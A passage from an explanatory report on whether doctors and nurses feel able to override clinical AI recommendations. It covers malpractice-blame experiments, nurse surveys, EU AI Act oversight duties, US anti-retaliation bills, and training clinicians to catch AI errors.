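Wrongly overriding a machine can also do serious harm. Pozzi and colleagues cite the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where someone overruled a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. They found little documentation of similar cases with medical AI. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* warns clinicians against dismissing AI too quickly out of overconfidence. Some of the cardiologists interviewed for the study said they would rely on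 the system if it confirmed their own view, which would make it useless when they were wrong.

There are good reasons not to call this courage. Following a recommendation is usually the safer choice for the professional, because she can point to it if the patient is harmed. A hospital that praised compliance as brave could also use the word against nurses like Hart. And a doctor who sets aside her pride may risk only her opinion of herself, in which case "humility" or "honesty" describes it better.

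These objections show that following the machine rarely takes courage, not that it never does. Whether it does depends on what the professional stands to lose. If Dr Parker changes her mind at her desk before anyone knows her plan, she is being honest rather than courageous. If she has already told her team that the system is wrong, she could lose some of their respect by admitting her mistake, and doing so for the patient's sake takes courage. To be courageous, a decision to follow or override the machine must also come from considered judgement. A nurse is not acting courageously if she follows an alert because she is afraid of her manager, or dismisses it because she is tired of alerts.

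## What does overriding cost, and why do professionals hold back?

A doctor or nurse with good grounds for overriding an AI may still hold back because of the possible consequences. In experiments, mock jurors usually judged doctors more harshly for going against an AI than for following it, and most harshly when the doctor also departed from standard care. Nurses describe more immediate deterrents, such as extra paperwork, needing permission and the threat of discipline. Most of this evidence is about what people fear or say they would do, so it doesn't show how often courts or employers actually punish someone for overriding.

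### What mock jurors blame a doctor for

Some legal scholars predicted that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend drug doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harmed her.

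Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. About a third of participants failed comprehension checks, which left 1,356 in the analysis.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and extended it to Germany (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In US malpractice trials, each side brings its own medical experts and a jury usually decides between them. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the case. The researchers therefore asked 248 German physicians to judge the case as medical experts, and 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults to judge it as jurors.

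The average ratings were:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave a non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave a non-standard dose against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

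(The paper gives the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

In the 2020 experiment, going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose she gave. Departing from the standard dose lowered it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI agreed. Among US adults in 2023, the two penalties were 0.42 and 0.29 points. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a replication, and the four ratings do fall in the same order, but the penalty for going against the AI was only about a third as large. The two studies recruited people differently and worded the question slightly differently, so the smaller penalty does not show that the public has become more tolerant of overriding.

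When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors gained no clear protection by rejecting it and giving the standard one, contrary to the scholars' prediction. US adults in 2020 rated accepting the unusual advice slightly higher than rejecting it.

All four groups gave their lowest rating to a doctor who went against both the AI and standard care. Hart was in a similar position, because the sepsis protocol called for the same fluids as the alert. Having a patient who is unlike most patients is one of the best reasons to override, but a professional who overrides for that reason will often be going against standard care too.

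German physicians were more lenient than jurors, with ratings about 0.67 points higher on average than those of US adults. German adults were slightly harsher than US adults, so the leniency probably comes from being a doctor rather than from being German. The physicians penalised a doctor for giving the non-standard dose only when it went against the AI's advice. A system that relies on experts may therefore be more lenient towards doctors overall but still put pressure on them to follow the AI. However, these physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may have had less experience of malpractice cases than court-appointed experts.

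### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

A trial published in NEJM AI in 2025 found a larger penalty. The trial recruited 1,334 US adults, 2 Minute Medicine reports. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants judged two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI made mistakes.

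In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. A radiologist's defense therefore gains little when the AI makes the same mistake, but it can suffer a lot when the AI catches what she missed.

Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. Only a third of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed and they learned how often its "clear" results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people often assume that AI gets everything right. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that jurors in a later experiment were also less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

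In both the chemotherapy and radiology experiments, the AI was right whenever the doctor disagreed with it, so the experiments measure the consequences of overriding it wrongly. A radiologist who dismisses a hundred false alarms will probably never have to defend those decisions in court, and will get no credit for them if she is sued over the next flag she dismisses. An easy way to protect herself is to act on more of the AI's flags, even if this means more unnecessary tests for patients.

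Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely her decision is to harm the patient in the first place. Let *h* be the chance of harm and *l* the chance that a jury finds her liable if harm occurs. If every harmed patient sues, her risk of losing a case is

*h* × *l*.

Suppose that *l* is 0.5 if she follows the AI and 0.75 if she overrides it, roughly as in the brain bleed case. If following the AI would harm 6 of every 100 patients like this one, she would lose 3 cases. (The rates of harm are invented.)

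If overriding would harm only 2 of every 100, she would lose 1.5 cases, so overriding is better for her patients and for her. If overriding would harm 5, it is still better for her patients, but she would lose 3.75 cases. She then needs moral courage, because she can protect a patient only by taking on more legal risk herself.

### What doctors say about liability

For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about an imaginary AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians looked at a mock-up of its screen and explained how they would use the tool. They assumed they would be responsible for whatever they prescribed. One said, "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's."

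The physicians were much less sure what the tool would record about them. When a doctor prescribes a drug with serious risks, her hospital's software may show a safety warning, and she has to click to confirm that she has read it. The click becomes part of the medical record. The physicians didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would count in the same way if a patient later sued. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals already keep AI findings permanently with the scans. It also cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

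This uncertainty could discourage doctors from reporting the tool's errors as well as from overriding it. One physician wondered whether noticing that the tool had left out a side effect would make her responsible for warning other doctors. She did not want to be liable for failing to catch the system's errors, so she would email her medical director instead of using the tool's feedback button. Her email might get the error fixed, but a doctor with less time might ignore the bad recommendation without reporting it, and the next person could encounter the same error.

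The physicians hoped to protect themselves by following guidelines, consulting a colleague and writing down the colleague's advice. A hospital policy that supported their decision would also help, much as the law's recommendation gave Kentucky judges some protection. One physician had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor was liable for harm after following a colleague's advice that went against the guidelines. He expected a court to treat AI advice the same way. The mock jurors were more forgiving of doctors who followed unusual AI advice, but they were rating a short story rather than a real case like the one he described.

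Doctors may also fear blame whichever way they decide. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, participants worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation. One said that a psychiatrist who trusted the AI would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. So fear of liability does not always lead doctors to follow the AI, though the experiments suggest that following it is usually legally safer.

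### A blood test at UC Davis

Nurses also have to consider their employer's rules. Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who found the BioButton's alarms unhelpful, told the Wall Street Journal about another case, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. An alert flagged one of her cancer patients as having sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because it had not taken his leukaemia into account. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

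Beebe called this moral distress. UC Davis described its rules differently, saying the protocol was recommended but not required. It said a nurse who strongly disagreed with an alert should use her judgement and contact the physician, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

Both accounts could be sincere. A hospital may regard a protocol as advice, while its nurses regard it as an order because they have seen how managers react when someone skips a step. Even if Beebe was mistaken about the rules, her fear could have stopped her from objecting. The hospital's exception may not reassure a nurse much, because she has to guess in advance whether a manager will think her decision was blatantly wrong.

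The negative test does not show that Beebe should have overridden the alert. Missing sepsis can kill a patient, while an unnecessary blood test usually does much less harm. If missing sepsis is 49 times as bad as doing an unnecessary test, the rule for facts and predictions would require her to be more than 98% sure that the test was unnecessary before overriding the alert. Hart's case was different because the fluids could have seriously harmed his patient. Beebe's stronger complaint was that she could not find out why the alert had fired, since an explanation might have changed her mind or given her a better argument to take to the physician.

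### Permission, paperwork and surveillance

Like Beebe, other nurses thought they needed permission to override AI. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% said they were not allowed to override it.

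Advisory Board (2024) reported that 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions about patients could not change the scores to reflect their own clinical judgement. These nurses may notice a fact that the system lacks and have no way to enter it. The figure appears to come from a National Nurses United survey with over 2,300 responses. The union says that 60% of respondents did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The union campaigns against how hospitals use AI, and nurses who had bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

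*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes workplaces where nurses struggle to find anyone to take their objections to. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on several real ones. She asked not to work a shift but worked it anyway because she could find no one able to override the scheduling software. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports nurses' complaints about Timpani, a scheduling program that HCA Healthcare uses in more than 130 hospitals. They said it scheduled them for six shifts in a row and on days they had asked to have off, and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

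The research consisted of eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states, followed by a workshop with about 60 nurses. All participants belonged to National Nurses United. HCA objected that comments from 16 union members are not a reasonable way to measure the software's impact. This is a fair objection to any claim about how common the problems are, and Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot say. But a small study can identify problems worth investigating, and HCA could help settle the matter by publishing how often managers change the program's schedules and how often units run short of staff.

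Overriding AI can also create extra work and feel unsafe for nurses who have permission to do it. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% of the 202 nurses in an August 2026 Black Book Research survey felt safe overriding AI. More than half (57%) had to produce extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers and other staff. About half said their employer used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching. Even if the sample was random, the 38% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and it measures how safe nurses felt rather than what happened to those who overrode AI.

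The same survey suggests that some nurses respond to these pressures by avoiding the system rather than openly disagreeing with it. Nearly half used workarounds to reduce alerts, 52% had changed the order of care or the timing of their notes to avoid negative flags, and a third had become less willing to report a near miss. Managers looking at a dashboard could easily mistake this avoidance for agreement with the AI and miss the objections they need to hear to fix the system.

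### Nurses who plan to override

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* found that nurses who felt less psychologically safe were more willing to override, the opposite of what we might expect if nurses hold back because they feel unsafe. The researchers surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing AI that scored patients' risk of getting worse, reordered task lists and suggested text for notes. Only about one nurse in five had received any formal training on it.

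The nurses rated how likely they would be to override, dismiss or change the AI's recommendation in eight imaginary situations. In one, a score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse dismisses the alert and continues with her plan. Total scores could range from 8 to 40 and averaged 14.3, so most nurses did not strongly intend to override.

Nurses with more alert fatigue, meaning they had grown tired of frequent alerts and less responsive to them, intended to override more. The average score for intention to override was 9.4 in the third of nurses with the least fatigue and 18.9 in the third with the most. The most fatigued nurses were also about three times as likely to say they would probably leave their job within a year (42% versus 13%).

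After the researchers adjusted for workload, sleep, age, shift pattern and other factors, nurses who scored five points higher on alert fatigue scored about 1.6 points higher on override intention. Those who scored five points higher on moral distress scored 1.1 points higher, and those who scored five points higher on psychological safety scored 1.1 points lower. All the factors together explained about a third of the differences in override intention between nurses.

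Moral distress accounted for about a third of the link between nurses' alert fatigue and their intention to override. Nurses with more alert fatigue tended to be more distressed, and more distressed nurses tended to have a stronger intention to override. This indirect link was about three times as strong among nurses with low psychological safety as among those with high.

The study also sorted nurses into three groups using six measures: alert fatigue, moral distress, mental workload, psychological safety, resilience and sleep. None of these measures trust in AI. The researchers named the groups afterwards by comparing their attitudes to AI:

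- The 77 nurses under the most strain (32%) had the strongest intention to override, and the researchers called them "algorithm-averse".
- The 98 nurses in the middle (41%) became the "balanced-trust" group.
- The 64 nurses under the least strain (27%) had the weakest intention to override and became the "over-trusting" group.

The last label is doubtful because nobody tested whether these nurses would accept a wrong recommendation. They also scored highest on a separate scale that the paper elsewhere treats as a measure of balanced trust. They slept better, felt safer in their teams and were less tired of alerts, so they may have had better working conditions and less reason to reject the AI's advice.

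The study gives good reason not to treat overriding as a sign of courage. It measured alert fatigue partly with the statement "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them". A nurse who does this has not made a considered judgement, and she may not be taking a personal risk if nobody notices. But a nurse who carefully examines the patient, decides that the alert is wrong and tells her manager could get the same override score. She might need more courage than most if her team has low psychological safety. To tell the two nurses apart, researchers would need to know whether each one checked the patient, what reason she had and what she risked by acting on it.

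The survey also can't show what causes nurses to want to override. Alert fatigue might make them dismiss recommendations, but nurses who already distrust AI might also find its alerts more tiring. Poor software could cause both, by producing so many false alarms that nurses tire of them and rightly ignore them. The finding about moral distress has the same problem, because the calculation assumes that alert fatigue comes before distress. The researchers measured both at the same time, so distress could just as well come first.

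A hospital could reduce unnecessary alerts on some randomly chosen wards and record what nurses do over the following months. If nurses on those wards dismissed fewer useful alerts than nurses elsewhere, that would be good evidence that alert fatigue had been part of the cause.

### What patients might think

A doctor may also worry about losing her patient's trust. All the physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed thought it important that an AI tool not damage this trust. One would avoid telling patients he had used AI, in case it suggested that he was "no better than the computer I sit in front of". If he then overrode the AI, the patient would not know about the disagreement.

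Tobia and colleagues think patients may be fairly comfortable with doctors who follow AI, because the public rated doctors who accepted its advice as more reasonable, even though the advice turned out to be wrong. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because the participants were judging a stranger's decision after the patient had been harmed. A patient deciding whether to trust her own doctor doesn't yet know who is right, and can ask the doctor to explain.

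The doctor's explanation may matter a great deal. A patient who hears only that her doctor disagrees with the computer could lose confidence in either one. But if Dr Parker explains that she is hesitating because of the earlier bleeding, the patient can see that the disagreement is about her own case. None of these studies measured whether such a conversation raises or lowers trust.

Telling the patient what the AI recommended also increases the doctor's legal risk. If Dr Parker withholds the drug and the clot gets worse, the patient will already know that the AI recommended treatment, and the radiology trial suggests that a jury could hold Dr Parker's disagreement with the AI against her. She could avoid some of this risk by not mentioning the AI, but the patient would then have less information for deciding about treatment.

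## Which rules and working arrangements protect a professional who overrides?

A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong needs to be able to override it, and to know that her employer won't punish her for a reasonable override. From December 2027, EU law will start to guarantee the ability to override many AI systems used in medicine and the courts. Protection from punishment is rarer. A US Senate bill that would provide it has not left committee, and California's governor vetoed a similar bill in September 2026. Hospitals can change how they work without a new law, but there is little direct evidence on which changes help.

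### The power to override in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which are legal but must meet strict requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. The article explicitly names automation bias and requires companies to help overseers stay aware of it.

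Hospitals and courts that use such a system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Together, the two articles come close to Funer and Wiesing's conditions for a doctor's autonomy, which were information, competence and the freedom to deviate.

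But the hospital chooses the overseers. If it chooses only physicians, a bedside nurse may still need permission to override. Neither article prohibits an employer from disciplining someone for overriding. The articles also apply to the AI system, but not to every rule a hospital builds around it. In Hart's case, a hospital could have let nurses dismiss the sepsis flag and still expected them to give the fluids, because the order came from the protocol and the charge nurse.

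The high-risk rules cover AI in medical devices and in laboratory tests on samples such as blood. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that lawmakers kept both under these rules after considering a proposal to move them to another part of the Act. A sepsis alert sold as a medical device would probably count. The rules also cover some other health software. The European Commission's example is a public authority's system that invites people to screenings such as mammograms and checks their eligibility. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care generally falls outside that category.

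For courts, the Act covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission treats software that drafts small claims decisions as high-risk, with no exception, because the draft is so close to the decision. This category excludes a law firm's own drafting tool, so it would not help the associate who doubts the partner's motion.

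None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, as the start date for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include the court and screening examples. The date for medical devices and other regulated products is August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Some older systems may have even longer under the Act's grace period, which the new law clarifies, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

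### American bills against retaliation

The most direct protection proposed in the United States is the *Right to Override Act*, a bill that Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced on October 9, 2025. It would require health care employers that use AI decision support to let professionals override it promptly when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers could not respond by firing or demoting professionals, giving them worse shifts or writing them poor reviews. Fines could reach $76,987 for a violation and $769,870 for a repeated one.

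The bill would also stop employers from sharing data on how often a particular professional follows or overrides AI. That would help nurses whose employers use such data in performance reviews. But the bill would protect professionals less in lawsuits than in their jobs, because the ban has an exception for malpractice and negligence cases. A doctor's override could still come up in front of a jury.

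National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The bill went to the Senate health committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) shows no action since.

California came closer to passing such a law. Assembly Bill 2575 would have banned retaliation against health workers for overriding AI and also for relying on it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), the bill's author, Liz Ortega, argued that employers press workers to defer to AI and that those workers risk blame when its advice fails. The bill would also have barred developers and hospitals from arguing in court that a clinician's failure to override their system freed them from liability, though they could still have argued that she shared the fault. This would have made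 it harder to turn a clinician into a moral crumple zone.

The California Nurses Association co-sponsored the bill, but the California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed it together with hospitals and health plans. In April 2026 their coalition argued that the bill would burden tools that clinicians had used successfully for years, such as medication safety alerts, and leave less time for patients. The bill protected physicians, but at that stage it also required their offices to give detailed information about every AI tool they used. Ortega then agreed to narrow the bill. The coalition still opposed it in August, when the California Hospital Association told senators in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that providers use AI to assist with care, not to make care decisions.

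An April amendment may have contributed to the bill's defeat. The earlier text protected any override the worker judged appropriate for the patient, but the amended text banned only retaliation "based solely on" the override or the reliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2575*, 2026). According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he called the "solely based on" standard impractical and said the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

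Both objections are reasonable. Employers rarely discipline someone for a single reason, so a hospital could punish a nurse for an override and cite notes she had filed late. A nursing or medical board would also be better placed than a labor official to decide whether an override was good medicine. Neither objection is an argument against protecting reasonable overrides, but they are reasons for a new bill to cover cases where the override was a substantial reason for the punishment, and to let clinicians judge the medicine.

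Newsom signed two bills that give weaker protection. From January 1, 2027, Assembly Bill 1979 requires health facilities and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. From July 1, 2027, Senate Bill 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. If a dashboard flags a nurse for ignoring alerts, the hospital will need other evidence before disciplining her, but it could still look for that evidence and then discipline her for overriding.

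Other states have passed laws that preserve clinicians' independent professional judgement when they use AI, and several bar health plans from making clinical decisions with AI alone, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). Such laws establish who makes the decision, but a nurse who legally has the final say can still fear how her manager will respond if she overrides the AI.

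### The New York contract and the Montefiore layoffs

Nurses can also bargain for protection. On January 10, 2026, nurses at several New York hospitals began a 41-day strike that won them a three-year contract with safeguards against AI. Within months, the two sides were disputing those safeguards, according to Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*.

Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses who reviewed patients' records and showed insurers that care was medically necessary. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, said their work had changed without explanation by the time they returned from a strike. About three months after their union, the New York State Nurses Association, raised this with management, all 12 received 45 days' notice. The union says that Datavant software replaced them and that this broke the contract. Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate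 and misleading" and describes the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork.

Whether Montefiore broke the contract depends on the contract's wording and on what the software does. If the software only assembles documents, "nonclinical" is a fair description. Shuler said her job often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning, which are harder to call paperwork. A safeguard that covers only clinical AI would give the hospital a reason to call a program nonclinical.

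The dispute is about replacing nurses, not punishing them for overriding, but the two issues are connected. A nurse who reviews a draft meant for an insurer can notice that it leaves out something important about the patient. If the hospital eliminates her job, a right to override the draft helps neither her nor the patient.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

A professional who overrides may also be safer if she can show she reached her own judgement first. The evidence is an experiment published in Nature Health on March 10, 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old emergency patient with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage.

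*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a preprint, compares jurors' decisions in two versions of a case. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with the AI's result, 74 of 140 did (52.9%). The difference of about 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points.

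The radiologist in the experiment's second version looked at the scan twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* acknowledges that either change could explain the result. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the AI's answer, would help separate the two. If jurors mainly reward extra care, a hospital could get the same benefit from a second look at only the disputed scans, which would take much less time.

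Even with two readings, more than half the jurors sided with the patient. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI give radiologists an incentive never to disagree.

The experiment measured blame, so it can't show whether reading first makes radiologists more accurate. The earlier studies of skin diagnosis suggest that forming a judgement first reduces automation bias without removing it.

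A year of recorded first judgements would also give Dr Parker the track record she needs to weigh her own predictions against the system's. But the record could hurt her if she writes down the right answer and then switches to the AI's wrong one, because a patient's lawyer can show the jury that she had it right at first. Nobody seems to have tested how jurors would react to that.

This arrangement works for scans, test results and legal research, where the professional can start work before opening the AI's answer, but not for an alert that interrupts a nurse before she has examined the patient.

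### Reasons, escalation and review

Many hospitals already ask for a reason when someone overrides the system. A short reason can be useful because it shows the kind of disagreement. If nurses keep writing "on dialysis" when they reject fluids, the people who run the system can change it to take dialysis into account, but a better prediction would not have helped when the reason is "patient refuses".

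Asking professionals for reasons may also discourage them from overriding. Judges in Kentucky may have followed the bail recommendation partly to avoid explaining themselves, and a nurse with six patients has even less time to explain than a judge does. A hospital could reduce this pressure by requiring only a few words and by sometimes asking nurses for a reason when they follow a recommendation too. No trial seems to have compared these options.

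A nurse who disagrees with a recommendation also needs someone to take her objection to. Hart's patient got a different treatment because a physician happened to overhear the argument. To avoid depending on chance, a hospital could name a person on every shift who has the authority to change the order and did not give it. The best evidence for this is indirect. Junior physicians in the intensive care simulation coped with unsafe doses partly by asking for help, though no senior colleague answered.

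Finally, a hospital can review overrides to learn from them rather than to assign blame. It also needs to review some of the recommendations that staff followed, because a review of overrides alone would miss the wrong recommendations that nobody overrode. In a hypothetical example, nurses on a ward receive 200 recommendations and override 40, and reviewers conclude that 30 of those overrides were right. The reviewers also check 40 of the 160 recommendations that the nurses followed and find that 4 were wrong, which suggests about 16 wrong ones among the 160. The nurses therefore caught about 30 of 46 wrong recommendations, or 65%.

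The argument for a review without blame is that people hide what they expect a manager to hold against them. This may explain why some nurses in the Black Book survey had become less willing to report near misses, but the survey did not test whether a blame-free review would change that. The Right to Override Act would set up a similar review by a committee that meets every quarter and has at least as many non-managers as managers. Its ban on sharing data about individuals would protect nurses, but it might also prevent reviewers from asking a particular nurse what she had seen. She could still volunteer an explanation, and is more likely to do so if she trusts the process. A blame-free review can still allow action against a nurse who dismisses alerts without looking at her patients.

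### A right to override without the time to use it

Critics of human oversight doubt that a formal right achieves much. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," one expert says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations assume an organisational chart meets their duty to assign oversight to competent people with authority and support.

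Lack of time is the most serious problem. If a nurse gets 20 alerts in a shift and needs six minutes to check each one properly, checking them all takes two hours, which she may not have. She has the right to override any alert, but she can do so responsibly only if she has checked it. A comment on Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* adds that Article 14 assumes there is still time to intervene when the person acts. A log may show that a nurse overrode an order for fluids but not that most of the fluid had already gone in.

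*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that there is no evidence that human oversight works. That claim is too strong, since the physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped most of the unsafe doses. But they were under no time pressure, so their success supports the point about time.

A hospital can provide that time by cutting unnecessary alerts or employing more staff, but a legal right can't. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that National Nurses United campaigns for legal limits on how many patients each nurse has, and wants more nurses instead of technology meant to replace them. The union has an obvious interest in more nursing jobs, but a nurse with fewer patients does have more time to notice when a recommendation doesn't fit one of them.

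The reply to the critics is that some professionals have had time to see the problem but hold back because they fear the consequences. Protection reduces the courage they need to act. Kentucky's bail recommendation may have worked this way, by giving judges some protection from blame. A rule that protected overrides might similarly free a nurse to act on a judgement she has already made, though it would not help a nurse who never had time to notice the catheter.

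Patients should not have to depend on getting an unusually brave nurse, so it is good for them when overriding takes less courage. But no rule would remove the need for courage completely. A right to override could have protected Hart's job, but it could not have protected his standing with the charge nurse or made him certain that he was right.

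## How are professionals taught to question AI advice?

A right to override helps a nurse only if she notices that something is wrong with the AI's output. Some medical schools and hospitals now teach learners to notice by having them study how AI systems fail, discuss ethics cases, practise on wrong outputs, or commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Nobody knows yet how well this works. In trials, doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong, but the trials did not compare them with doctors who had never taken such a course.

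### Lessons on how AI fails

Medical schools still offer little formal teaching about AI, and most of it is conceptual or lecture-based, according to *How to Teach Generative Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Medical Education*. Students already use LLMs to study and draft notes, but their teachers rarely show them how to check an output against guidelines or original research.

*Bridging the gap between AI and traditional teaching methods in medical education* proposes a module in which students first learn to classify a tool as a generative model, a predictive algorithm or clinically validated decision support, because each calls for a different level of trust. They then interpret the tool's performance figures, ask whether anyone has validated it outside the place where it was developed, and look for bias. In a suggested laboratory exercise, they run an AI model for skin conditions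 on data from different racial and ethnic groups and compare the results.

Performance figures are worth teaching because the same alert can be reliable on one ward and usually wrong on another. Suppose a hypothetical alert flags 90% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who don't. On a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients include 20 with the condition and 980 without it. The alert flags 18 of the first group and 98 of the second, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct. On a ward where 30% have sepsis, 270 of 340 flags per 1,000 patients are correct, or about 79%. A nurse who moves between the two wards should give a flag more weight on the second.

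A workshop at the Mayo Clinic fits a lesson of this kind into 30 minutes. Stephenson, Daum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, designed it for residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. After ten minutes on the limits of LLMs, the residents ask any LLM they like about an invented patient and compare the answers in groups of two or three. The answers often differ, and it isn't always obvious which is right. Only then does the teacher introduce a method for checking them:

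- Internal validation means rephrasing the question, asking the LLM to justify its answer, and probing for uncertainty.
- External verification means comparing its claims with guidelines, research or the sources it cites.
- Contextual application means asking whether the verified answer suits this patient's circumstances, preferences and values.

Internal validation is the weakest of these checks, because an LLM can give the same wrong answer every time. Contextual application is the only one that would help the woman with severe lung disease who refuses ventilation.

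After the workshop, 79.5% of the residents who responded felt confident that they could appraise AI output, compared with 60.4% before it. The share worried about inaccurate predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%. The surveys were anonymous, with 53 responses before and 44 after, so the researchers could not track changes in individual residents. They also did not test whether residents caught more errors, and a resident who feels more confident without becoming more skilful may check less.

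### Practice on wrong answers

A study at Imperial College London suggests that even final-year medical students find it hard to catch AI errors. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) gave the students ten clinical cases with GPT-3.5's answers, five of which were wrong, and asked how accurate each answer was. According to a later paper, *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, the students were only 56% accurate at identifying errors. If that figure covers all ten answers, guessing would have given 50%.

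Teachers can give students practice by collecting wrong outputs in advance. In a class described in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered Answers to Questions in Genomic Medicine*, medical students in their first month critique ten fixed sets of ChatGPT answers. They compare their critiques in small groups and get individual feedback on the references they cite. Because the answers are fixed, teachers can prepare for likely criticisms, whereas letting students write their own prompts would have produced more than 150 different outputs. But students who see only one answer to each question don't learn how much an LLM's answers can vary, which the Mayo residents discovered for themselves.

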